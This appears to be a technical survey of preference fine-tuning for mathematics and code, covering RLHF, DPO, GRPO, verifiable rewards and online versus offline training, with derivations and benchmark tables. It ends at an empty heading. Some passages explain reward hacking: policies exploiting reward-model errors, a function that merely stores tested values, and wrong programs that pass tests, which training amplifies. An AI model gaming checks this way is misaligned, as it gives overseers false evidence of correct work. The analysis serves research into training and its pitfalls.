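# Preference fine-tuning for reasoning, code and mathematics: execution feedback, online training and verifiable rewards

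## How fine-tuning moved from human rankings to checked answers

Preference fine-tuning methods train a language model on judgements of its answers. A judge compares two answers to the same question or scores a single answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those judged better. The methods became widely known in 2022 for turning raw language models into helpful assistants, with people as the judges. Researchers have since applied much the same methods to mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, where a computer can often judge the answers instead.

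Fine-tuning starts from a *base model*. Developers make one by pre-training a neural network, which means adjusting its parameters to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a series of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

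*Supervised fine-tuning* is the first step in that conversion. The developer collects prompts with good answers and continues next-token training on them, so that the model learns to imitate the answers. This method is limited because the model gets no feedback on answers it writes itself.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. An *attempt* (many papers write "rollout") is one complete answer sampled from the policy. Two attempts at the same prompt will usually differ, and preference fine-tuning relies on this variation because one attempt may be better than the other.

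### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took its standard form with OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 in three steps, with about 40 contractors as labelers.

1. The labelers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers used these for supervised fine-tuning. This step had about 13,000 training prompts.
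2. For 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. The researchers fitted a *reward model* to the rankings: a second language model, with six billion parameters, whose output is a single number.
3. For 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

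The second step needs a bridge from rankings to numbers. A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical tool for paired comparisons such as chess games, links each pair to a difference in scores. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, the probability that a labeler prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

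$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices labelers actually made come out as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

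The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of labelers whose data they had not seen with 70%. A reward model therefore predicts a labeler's choices about as well as a second labeler would. That is respectable, but many answers still get scores they do not deserve, and a policy trained against the reward model for long enough will find some of them.

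For this reason the third step does not maximise reward alone. The objective is the expected reward minus β times a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy π_ref is normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely give. Making an answer ten times as likely as it is under the reference lowers its reward by about 2.3β. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point to raise its score. The final InstructGPT models were also trained with a term that maintained their prediction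 of ordinary pre-training text, because RLHF had lowered results on several public language benchmarks.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. These results measure only the preferences of the same kind of rater who supplied the training signal. Such measurements suited what customers were asking for, because about 57% of the prompts were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and a short story or a list of ideas contains little that can be checked.

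### A narrow term and a wide one

In the RLHF Book, Lambert divides post-training, the work that follows pre-training, into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Preference fine-tuning in this narrow sense fits the model to human preferences, which largely concern style and qualities that are hard to measure. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, separates these two stages in the same way. It first tunes on preferences with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and then applies RLVR.

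From here on, "preference fine-tuning" has its wider meaning, which covers any training on comparisons or scores of answers, whoever or whatever does the scoring. The term is imprecise, because a failed test is a fact about a program and not a preference. But the objective above is the same whether the reward r comes from a reward model or a test suite. Much of the research changes the source of the reward or of the attempts, and the narrower meaning would include only part of that work. Three extensions matter most.

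*Execution feedback* is the result of running a program, and it can serve as the reward. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran each generated program against unit tests (small checks with known inputs and outputs). They set the reward at −1.0 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. Execution feedback can also be text, such as an error message, that the model reads before trying again. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) separates preference training methods such as CodeDPO, which learn from self-generated preference pairs without execution feedback, from methods that take their reward from running the code.

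In *online training*, the current policy writes new answers at every step. Offline training uses a fixed stock of answers from before the run, and semi-online training refreshes the stock at intervals. InstructGPT's third step was already online, since PPO trained on fresh answers throughout, although the reward model that scored them had learned mostly from the answers of earlier, supervised models. DPO made offline training popular and reduced the compute it required. By spring 2024, *How RLHF works, part 2*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, listed the return of online data among the field's next steps, along with reasoning and code.

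*Verifiable rewards* replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Verifiable rewards are usually used for mathematics and code, but an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs can also be verified. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues trained on constraints of this type.

Lambert's chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* uses two questions to show the difference between answers that need judgment and answers that code can check. The first asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Many different answers would do, and no rule can rank them, so a reward model has to weigh their clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. The second asks for the sum of the primes below 20. The model writes out its addition and puts the result in a box, a convention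 from mathematical typesetting. A line of code then extracts the result and compares it with the correct answer, 77.

That line of code doesn't check the addition. An attempt with two errors that cancel gets full reward, and a flawless derivation with the answer outside the box may get none. Tests for programs have a similar problem. Lambert's example is a Fibonacci function tested at 0, 1 and 10, and a function that merely stored those three values would also pass. Verifiable rewards remove the labelers' disagreements, but they often check less than the developer wanted.

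### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Training on checked answers dates back to March 2022, the same month as InstructGPT. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, used the improved model to generate the next batch, and repeated this until performance stopped improving. The model couldn't learn from problems it always failed, so for these they revealed the answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

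Although STaR looks like supervised fine-tuning, the paper points out that its filter amounts to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the procedure approximates a policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning update. CodeRL followed in July 2022 and explicitly used reinforcement learning on test results.

In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt at a problem against the average of a group of attempts at it. This saves the memory that PPO uses for a second network. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the paper's instruction-tuned model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. That spring, Meta credited preference training with improving Llama 3's reasoning and coding. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, Meta said the model could sometimes produce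 the right chain of reasoning but could not select it, and that training on rankings taught it to do so.

OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, in January 2025. Lambert counts them as the first models to deploy reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) successfully, but describes the change more as a reallocation of training stages and priorities than as a new kind of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. The team had first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but a programming task has many correct solutions, and "verifiable" covers such tasks as well as those with a single true answer. According to Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, such training was so routine by December 2026 that reinforcement learning on balance used more compute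 than pre-training.

### Counting solved problems

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets, because attempts vary. *pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt, and *pass@k* is the share that at least one of k attempts solves. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore has about a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and about a 96% chance within 64. The gap can be very wide in practice. On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, Le and colleagues reported just over 2% at pass@1 and over 20% at pass@1000.

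Models with the same pass@1 can also differ considerably. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at any k, while one that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% but a pass@64 of practically 100%. Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt. Without a verifier, one can choose the most common final answer, which over 64 samples raised the score of Shao and colleagues' model on MATH from 51.7% to 60.9%.

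Four benchmarks recur in this research:

- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems from MATH, with final answers that a program can compare.
- AIME is a yearly American contest for strong secondary-school students, in two papers of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- CodeContests sets problems from programming competitions, and a solution must pass hidden tests.
- SWE-bench presents real issues from open-source Python projects and asks for a change to the code that makes the project's tests pass.

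On AIME a single problem is worth more than three points of a year's score, so small differences there mean little.

The evidence that these methods work varies in strength. A proof can establish which policy an objective favours, but only under assumptions that a real training run may break. Controlled comparisons change one ingredient at a time, mostly on small models. For the largest models, the evidence comes from the developers' own training reports, and hardly anyone can afford to repeat such a run with a stage left out. Comparisons of pass@k before and after training give some evidence on the harder question of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Measurements of compute indicate how long the gains continue. Models sometimes pass the check without doing the task, and these cases indicate how far to trust the scores.

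## Theory of learning from comparisons and from checks

A verifier or a reward model gives a finished answer a single score, which doesn't specify how to change the billions of parameters that produced the answer. The rules for turning scores into parameter updates start from one short calculation, which shows how much GRPO and DPO have in common and which problems neither can learn from.

### From a reward to a change in the parameters

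Write θ for the policy's parameters and fix one prompt x. The expected reward is a sum over every possible answer:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

To raise J, one moves θ along its gradient ∇J. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is the sum of r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x). Nobody can list all the answers in that sum. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and therefore

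$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big].$$

The right-hand side, called the *policy gradient*, is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample of them is enough to estimate it. Lambert's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a direction times a weight. The direction, ∇log π, is the change in the parameters that makes the answer more likely, and the weight is how good the answer was. Many implementations treat the whole answer as a single action, so every token in it gets the same weight. An unnecessary step in a correct derivation then gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

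With rewards of 0 and 1, this rule raises the probability of correct answers and ignores wrong ones. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise, and the average stays the same as long as b does not depend on the answer. This is because the subtracted term averages to b times the sum of ∇π over all answers, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The difference A = r − b is the *advantage*. If b is close to the policy's usual reward on the prompt, answers better than usual have a positive advantage and become more likely, and the others become less likely.

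Sampling from a large model is expensive, so developers want several updates from each batch of attempts. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x), where π_old is the policy that did the sampling. Maximising the average of ρA gives the ordinary policy gradient at the start, where ρ = 1. Further out, nothing in ρA would stop the optimiser from making one lucky answer a hundred times as likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed that incentive by clipping the ratio:

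$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\big].$$

With ε = 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, and an answer with a negative advantage stops once it is 20% less likely. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, the clip does not apply when an update has moved a probability the wrong way. If a good answer has become less likely, for example, the full gradient still acts to make it more likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the version without a clip averaged −0.39 and the version with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Language-model implementations usually compute the probability ratio token by token.

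### The group average

PPO gets its baseline from a value function, a further network that predicts the expected reward and that may be as large as the policy. GRPO, the algorithm of Shao and colleagues, drops this network and samples a group of N attempts at the same problem. Attempt i, with reward R_i, has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}.$$

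The clipped objective and the KL penalty stay as they were.

If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt then gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two correct attempts have the same total weight as the six wrong ones. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, for a success rate of p, each correct attempt gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)).

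| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update mostly reinforces the rare success on a hard problem and mostly penalises the rare failure on an easy one. When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the compute spent on those attempts produces no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

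*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of N attempts is mixed, with both successes and failures, as 1 − p^N − (1−p)^N, where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. With eight attempts, the chance is 90% for a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time, but only about 8% at a success rate of 1% or 99%. A training set therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always, and these change as the model improves.

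Training on a mixed group can still make a correct method less likely. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and one-tenth of its correct attempts, or 5% of all attempts, use an unusual method. By the formula of Plyusov and colleagues, the chance that a group is mixed but contains no example of the unusual method is 45% with two attempts, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Updating on such a group raises the probability of the common method, and because probabilities add up to 1, the probability of the unusual method can fall. The risk is highest at the middling sizes that most budgets allow, because half of all groups of two are all correct or all wrong and change nothing, while very large groups usually include the unusual method. However, the analysis treats answers as separate items in a list, whereas a real network shares parameters between them, so reinforcing one correct method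 might also help another.

### The best policy under a KL penalty, and DPO

The objective of RLHF, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

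$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression for r into the objective. The reference policy cancels, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

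With a verifier, the reward is 1 or 0, and the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^{1/β} before rescaling. If the reference policy succeeds 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the correct answers get a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 against 0.8 for the wrong ones, and the success rate at the optimum is 1.48 / 2.28, or about 65%. The success rate would be 40% with β = 1 and over 99.9% with β = 0.1.

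At the exact optimum, the probability of every correct answer to a problem is multiplied by the same factor, so a rare correct method keeps its share relative to a common one. A problem that the reference policy never solves stays unsolved at any β, and pass@k cannot fall on any problem, for any k. If training does narrow a model's range of solutions, the cause must be the sampling and the updates rather than the objective.

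Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the rearranged formula to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. It expresses a reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains, s(y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), acts as an implicit reward for the answer y. Fitting the preferences then means minimising

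$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where y_w is the preferred answer of a pair and y_l the other one. Each update moves the parameters along ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l), with a weight that is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round and small when they already rank it correctly by a wide margin.

This loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. Suppose both start at 10%, and training takes the better one to 8% and the worse one to 1%. The loss has improved, but the better answer has become less likely, and 11 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers in a model with 1.4 billion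 parameters. In a larger model trained on pairs that differed more, the preferred answers became more likely.

### Right answers against wrong ones

A verifier can supply DPO's pairs without any labelers. It checks several sampled attempts at a problem, and each correct attempt can be paired with each wrong one. A group of 8 attempts with 2 correct gives 12 such pairs. A group that is all correct or all wrong gives none, so DPO, like GRPO, cannot learn from it.

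At the optimum for rewards of 1 and 0, DPO's implicit rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by exactly 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that margin corresponds to labelers who choose the right answer 73% of the time, but a verifier always chooses it. With a verifier's labels, the loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit, and how far the policy moves depends on when training stops as well as on β. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyse a version of DPO that avoids this problem by using least squares to fit the margin to the actual difference in rewards, which would be 1 with a verifier.

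DPO becomes an online method when the current policy writes the attempts. Its relation to GRPO is then close, and a little algebra makes it exact for the first step. Leave out clipping and the KL term, and collect the correct and the wrong attempts of a GRPO group. The update is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\text{average of } \nabla\log\pi \text{ over right attempts} \;-\; \text{average of } \nabla\log\pi \text{ over wrong attempts}\Big).$$

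Online DPO on all the right-wrong pairs, with the current policy as its reference, gives the same difference of averages times β/2. GRPO and DPO therefore push the policy in the same direction on a given problem, but they weight problems differently. GRPO gives most weight to problems with a success rate near one half, while DPO's weighting depends on how many pairs the developer draws from each problem. Later in the run, DPO gives less weight to pairs with a wide margin, while GRPO's clip limits each round of updates. Whether these differences matter in practice is an empirical question. Plyusov and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues that connects GRPO with groups of two to DPO.

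### What sampling during training could add

Online RLHF fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, then uses it to score new attempts from the policy. It is not obvious why this should work better than fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. By the data-processing inequality, fitting a reward model cannot add information to the comparisons and may lose some, and the policy's own samples bring in no new human judgements.

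*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this suspicion under idealised assumptions. Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions, that the optimiser finds the exact best solution at each stage, and, in the simplest version, that a bonus for randomness replaces the reference policy. The results match because both methods maximise the likelihood of the same data over the same set of candidates, expressed in different forms. A second version restores the reference policy and gives the same result for DPO, provided that the set of policies considered includes the optimal ones.

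An experiment by Swamy and colleagues contradicts the theorem's prediction. They trained models to summarise posts with online and offline DPO, using the same comparisons, starting checkpoint, optimiser and number of steps for both. Online DPO, which used a learned reward model to score its summaries, had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO, as judged by GPT-4o. At least one of the theorem's premises must therefore not hold in practice. The researchers suspect the unstated assumption that a good reward model and a good policy are equally easy to learn from limited data.

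Their alternative rests on the *generation-verification gap*, the observation that for many tasks it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. In a maze, for example, a model can learn to recognise a solution by comparing a few successful routes with routes that fail or pass through walls, whereas learning the policy directly requires examples that show which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model becomes accurate with relatively little data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, this two-stage procedure is equivalent to a maximum-likelihood fit within that smaller set of policies.

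This explanation predicts that the online advantage should vanish where checking is as hard as generating. When the team cut the summaries to two words, online training gained about one percentage point at most. They then scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference, a reward that a model could learn in full only by memorising the references, and online training gained nothing. These are good tests, though both come from one task and small models. The weakest premise is that networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples. The paper supports it by citing several rival theories of deep learning, but nobody has measured the complexity of these reward models and policies.

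Swamy and colleagues extend their result to reward models *learned* from a verifier's labels, but verifiable rewards change the argument more than their framing suggests. When the verifier itself runs during training, each check of a new attempt adds a label that the original dataset did not contain, so the data-processing inequality no longer limits online training to the information in that dataset. The theoretical case for online training is therefore stronger for mathematics and code than for human preferences, and there it does not depend on a theory of how networks learn.

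Tajwar and colleagues give a different reason to expect a gain, which concerns speed. All the standard methods would reach the same policy, they note, given full data coverage and infinite computation, so any difference must come from the path. They compare two ways of moving a distribution p towards a target q. Supervised training on good answers minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which penalises p for missing anything that q makes likely. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples minimises the reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), which penalises p for putting probability where q has little. Take two answers with the same current probability p. One gradient step of size η separates them, in log-probability, by

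$$\eta\,(q_1 - q_2) \;\;\text{(forward)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\, p\, \log(q_1/q_2) \;\;\text{(reverse)}.$$

If two answers each have a probability of 30% and their targets are 50% and 1%, a reverse KL step separates their logits by 1.17η and a forward KL step by 0.49η. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the reverse divergence moves probability faster. DPO has a related effect because it pushes down the probability of rejected answers.

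The factor p in the reverse step is also the argument's main weakness. If both answers have probability 1%, the reverse step separates them by only 0.04η, and the forward step is much faster. The theorem therefore requires p to exceed a minimum. An online method learns slowly about answers that the policy rarely writes, and on a hard problem those are the correct ones. This seems to conflict with the paper's experiments, where online sampling helped most when the best answers were unlikely at the start. But several of those experiments used graded rewards (shorter answers scored higher, for example), so the policy could improve in small steps. A verifier that returns 0 until the whole answer is right gives no reward for partial progress. The proof covers a single gradient step on a list of answers with independent parameters, and the paper states that it derives no rigorous statistical guarantees.

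### Coverage and sharpening

Both theories have to deal with *coverage*, which is whether the data contain the answers that matter. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved, according to a summary by Swamy and colleagues, that offline methods such as DPO need stronger coverage than online RLHF because they cannot hold the policy close to the reference. DPO's loss depends on the policy's probabilities only for answers in the dataset, so it does not reflect a shift in probability towards some strange answer outside it. A KL penalty computed on fresh attempts reflects the shift as soon as the policy starts to produce that answer.

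The proof shows that online and offline methods have different requirements. It can explain the whole advantage of online training only if drift from the reference is what holds offline methods back, and the evidence for that is mixed. Swamy and colleagues point out that adding a KL penalty to DPO closes only part of the gap, and that they still found a gap when they used the same regulariser for both online and offline training.

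Huang and colleagues ask how many samples a model needs to improve itself without any outside judge. In their main analysis the reward for an answer is the probability that the base model gives to it. *Sharpening* means training the model until it nearly always produces its single most likely answer, which is hard to find by sampling when the model spreads its probability over very many answers. Their measure of difficulty is the coverage coefficient

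$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

where y*(x) is the most likely answer to prompt x. If that answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100. The hardest prompts dominate the average: with a probability of 50% on nine prompts out of ten and 0.1% on the tenth, it is about 102.

In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and evaluates their probabilities provably needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C_cov. Fine-tuning on the best of many samples needs close to this minimum. A version of DPO needs similar coverage, and also a clear margin between the most likely answer and the runner-up. Reinforcement learning can need fewer samples if it explores deliberately, with a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. The number it needs depends on how far experience with some answers carries over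 to others, and for one simple family of models it needs exponentially fewer.

With a verifier, the average number of attempts needed for the first success on a problem is 1 divided by the success rate, which has the same form as the coverage coefficient. The lesson about hard prompts therefore applies to verifiers too, at least for methods that only sample and filter. It is less certain that exploration would help as much. Huang and colleagues demonstrate the exponential saving for models that are linear in known features, and in the worst case the quantity that replaces C_cov can be as large as a coverage coefficient. Standard GRPO also has no exploration bonus. Sharpening relies on the most likely answer being a good one, which is often true for questions the model half knows but false for popular misconceptions.

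### How far GRPO can raise a success rate

Mroueh follows GRPO through many rounds. In each, the policy maximises the group-normalised reward minus the KL penalty, exactly and without clipping, and the new success rate determines the advantages in the next round. The reward is binary. The calculation resembles the one for π*, except that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p_ref, the rate after round n satisfies

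$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero (it has nothing to do with PPO's clip). The exponential is always greater than 1. Any rate at which the sequence settles must therefore lie above p_ref, as long as p_ref is neither 0 nor 1. This is the sense in which GRPO amplifies success.

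From the same starting success rate of 20% with β = 0.5, the optimum under plain rewards was 65%, whereas GRPO reaches 97% in the first round and almost 100% in the second. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which shrinks as the attempts become uniform, so the same reward counts for more. The same β therefore restrains GRPO much less than it restrains the textbook objective. Mroueh proves that the success rate converges, but only for starting points near the limit and under a condition on β, and reports a failure with β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%.

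The theory's most doubtful assumption is that training maximises the objective exactly. In a small test on school-level word problems, GRPO with β = 0.1 raised the success rate of a half-billion-parameter model from 21% to 37.5%. The recursion predicts a limit close to 100% for any problem that the model solves even once in 50 attempts. Part of the shortfall agrees with the theory, since problems with a starting rate of zero hardly improved. Much of the rest presumably arose because the run made only one pass through its training problems and the test used different ones.

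### Questions that the proofs leave open

PPO, GRPO and DPO have closely related optima, but no training run reaches them. Theorems about these optima therefore do not rank the methods after a thousand updates, and most of the practical choices (how many attempts per problem, how often to refresh them, when to stop) concern the course of training. Even the best explanation of the advantage of online training does not predict how much data would remove it. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons, yet it stayed roughly constant at every dataset size they tried.

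The formulas for π* and for GRPO's success rate also treat each problem separately. A lookup table with one correct answer per training problem would satisfy them but be useless on any other problem. Huang and colleagues do cover new prompts, provided that these come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Developers train on contest problems with known answers in the hope that the model will also reason better about questions without known answers, and none of these theorems addresses whether it will.

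The proofs also don't account for errors in the reward. Suppose 20% of a policy's programs are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 70% fail. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy passes the tests 76% of the time and is correct 51% of the time. As β shrinks, the pass rate approaches 100% but the share of correct programs approaches only two-thirds, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of both kinds of passing program by the same factor. If the policy starts with 1% correct programs and 10% that are wrong but pass, raising the pass rate to 100% in this way would make only about 9% of its programs correct. Mroueh's amplification theorem would hold in both cases because it defines success as a reward of 1.

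## Controlled comparisons of offline and online training

To measure how much accuracy a model loses by learning from old answers, the most useful experiments start every run from the same model and problems, and vary how often the policy generates new answers. This design can isolate the effect of that choice for one model, but most of these experiments are too small to establish whether the ranking of offline and online training also holds for much larger models or for reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

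### From one batch of answers to new answers at every step

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared training setups ranging from fully offline to fully online. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned. One copy of the model generated answers and a second copy trained on them. The first copy received the second's weights every s training steps. Training is online when s = 1, while in the offline runs the first copy kept its original weights.

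The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. The team removed proofs, which a program can't check by comparing answers, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess. That left about 261,000 problems. Each DPO training pair contained one correct and one wrong attempt at the same problem, both chosen at random. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500, on held-out NuminaMath problems and on AMC23, a set of American contest problems.

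| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, online | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, online | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved about half the gain of online DPO, and updating the model that writes the training responses every 100 steps was enough to recover the rest. The MATH-500 scores in the last four rows lie within 1.7 points of one another, with standard errors of just over one point, so their order means little. Those errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem from a single trained model, so a second training run could differ by more.

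The runs differed in DPO's reference model as well as in the freshness of the answers. The offline run kept the starting model as the reference, while the semi-online and online mathematics runs updated the reference together with the copy of the model that generated answers. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, so it may account for some of the gap. It also kept training stable. When Lanchantin and colleagues held the reference fixed in online DPO, the answers could shrink to almost nothing and accuracy fell. Short answers were more often correct early in the run, and the policy continued to shorten its answers too much.

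The algebra in the previous section implies that online DPO on all right-wrong pairs should push the policy in the same direction as GRPO, and the experiments are consistent with this. Training on every pair instead of one random pair made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. For GRPO, increasing the group size from four attempts to eight raised MATH-500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, while twelve attempts gave 57.6%. Both methods also greatly reduced the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, and an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this.

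### Chat tasks and mixed rewards

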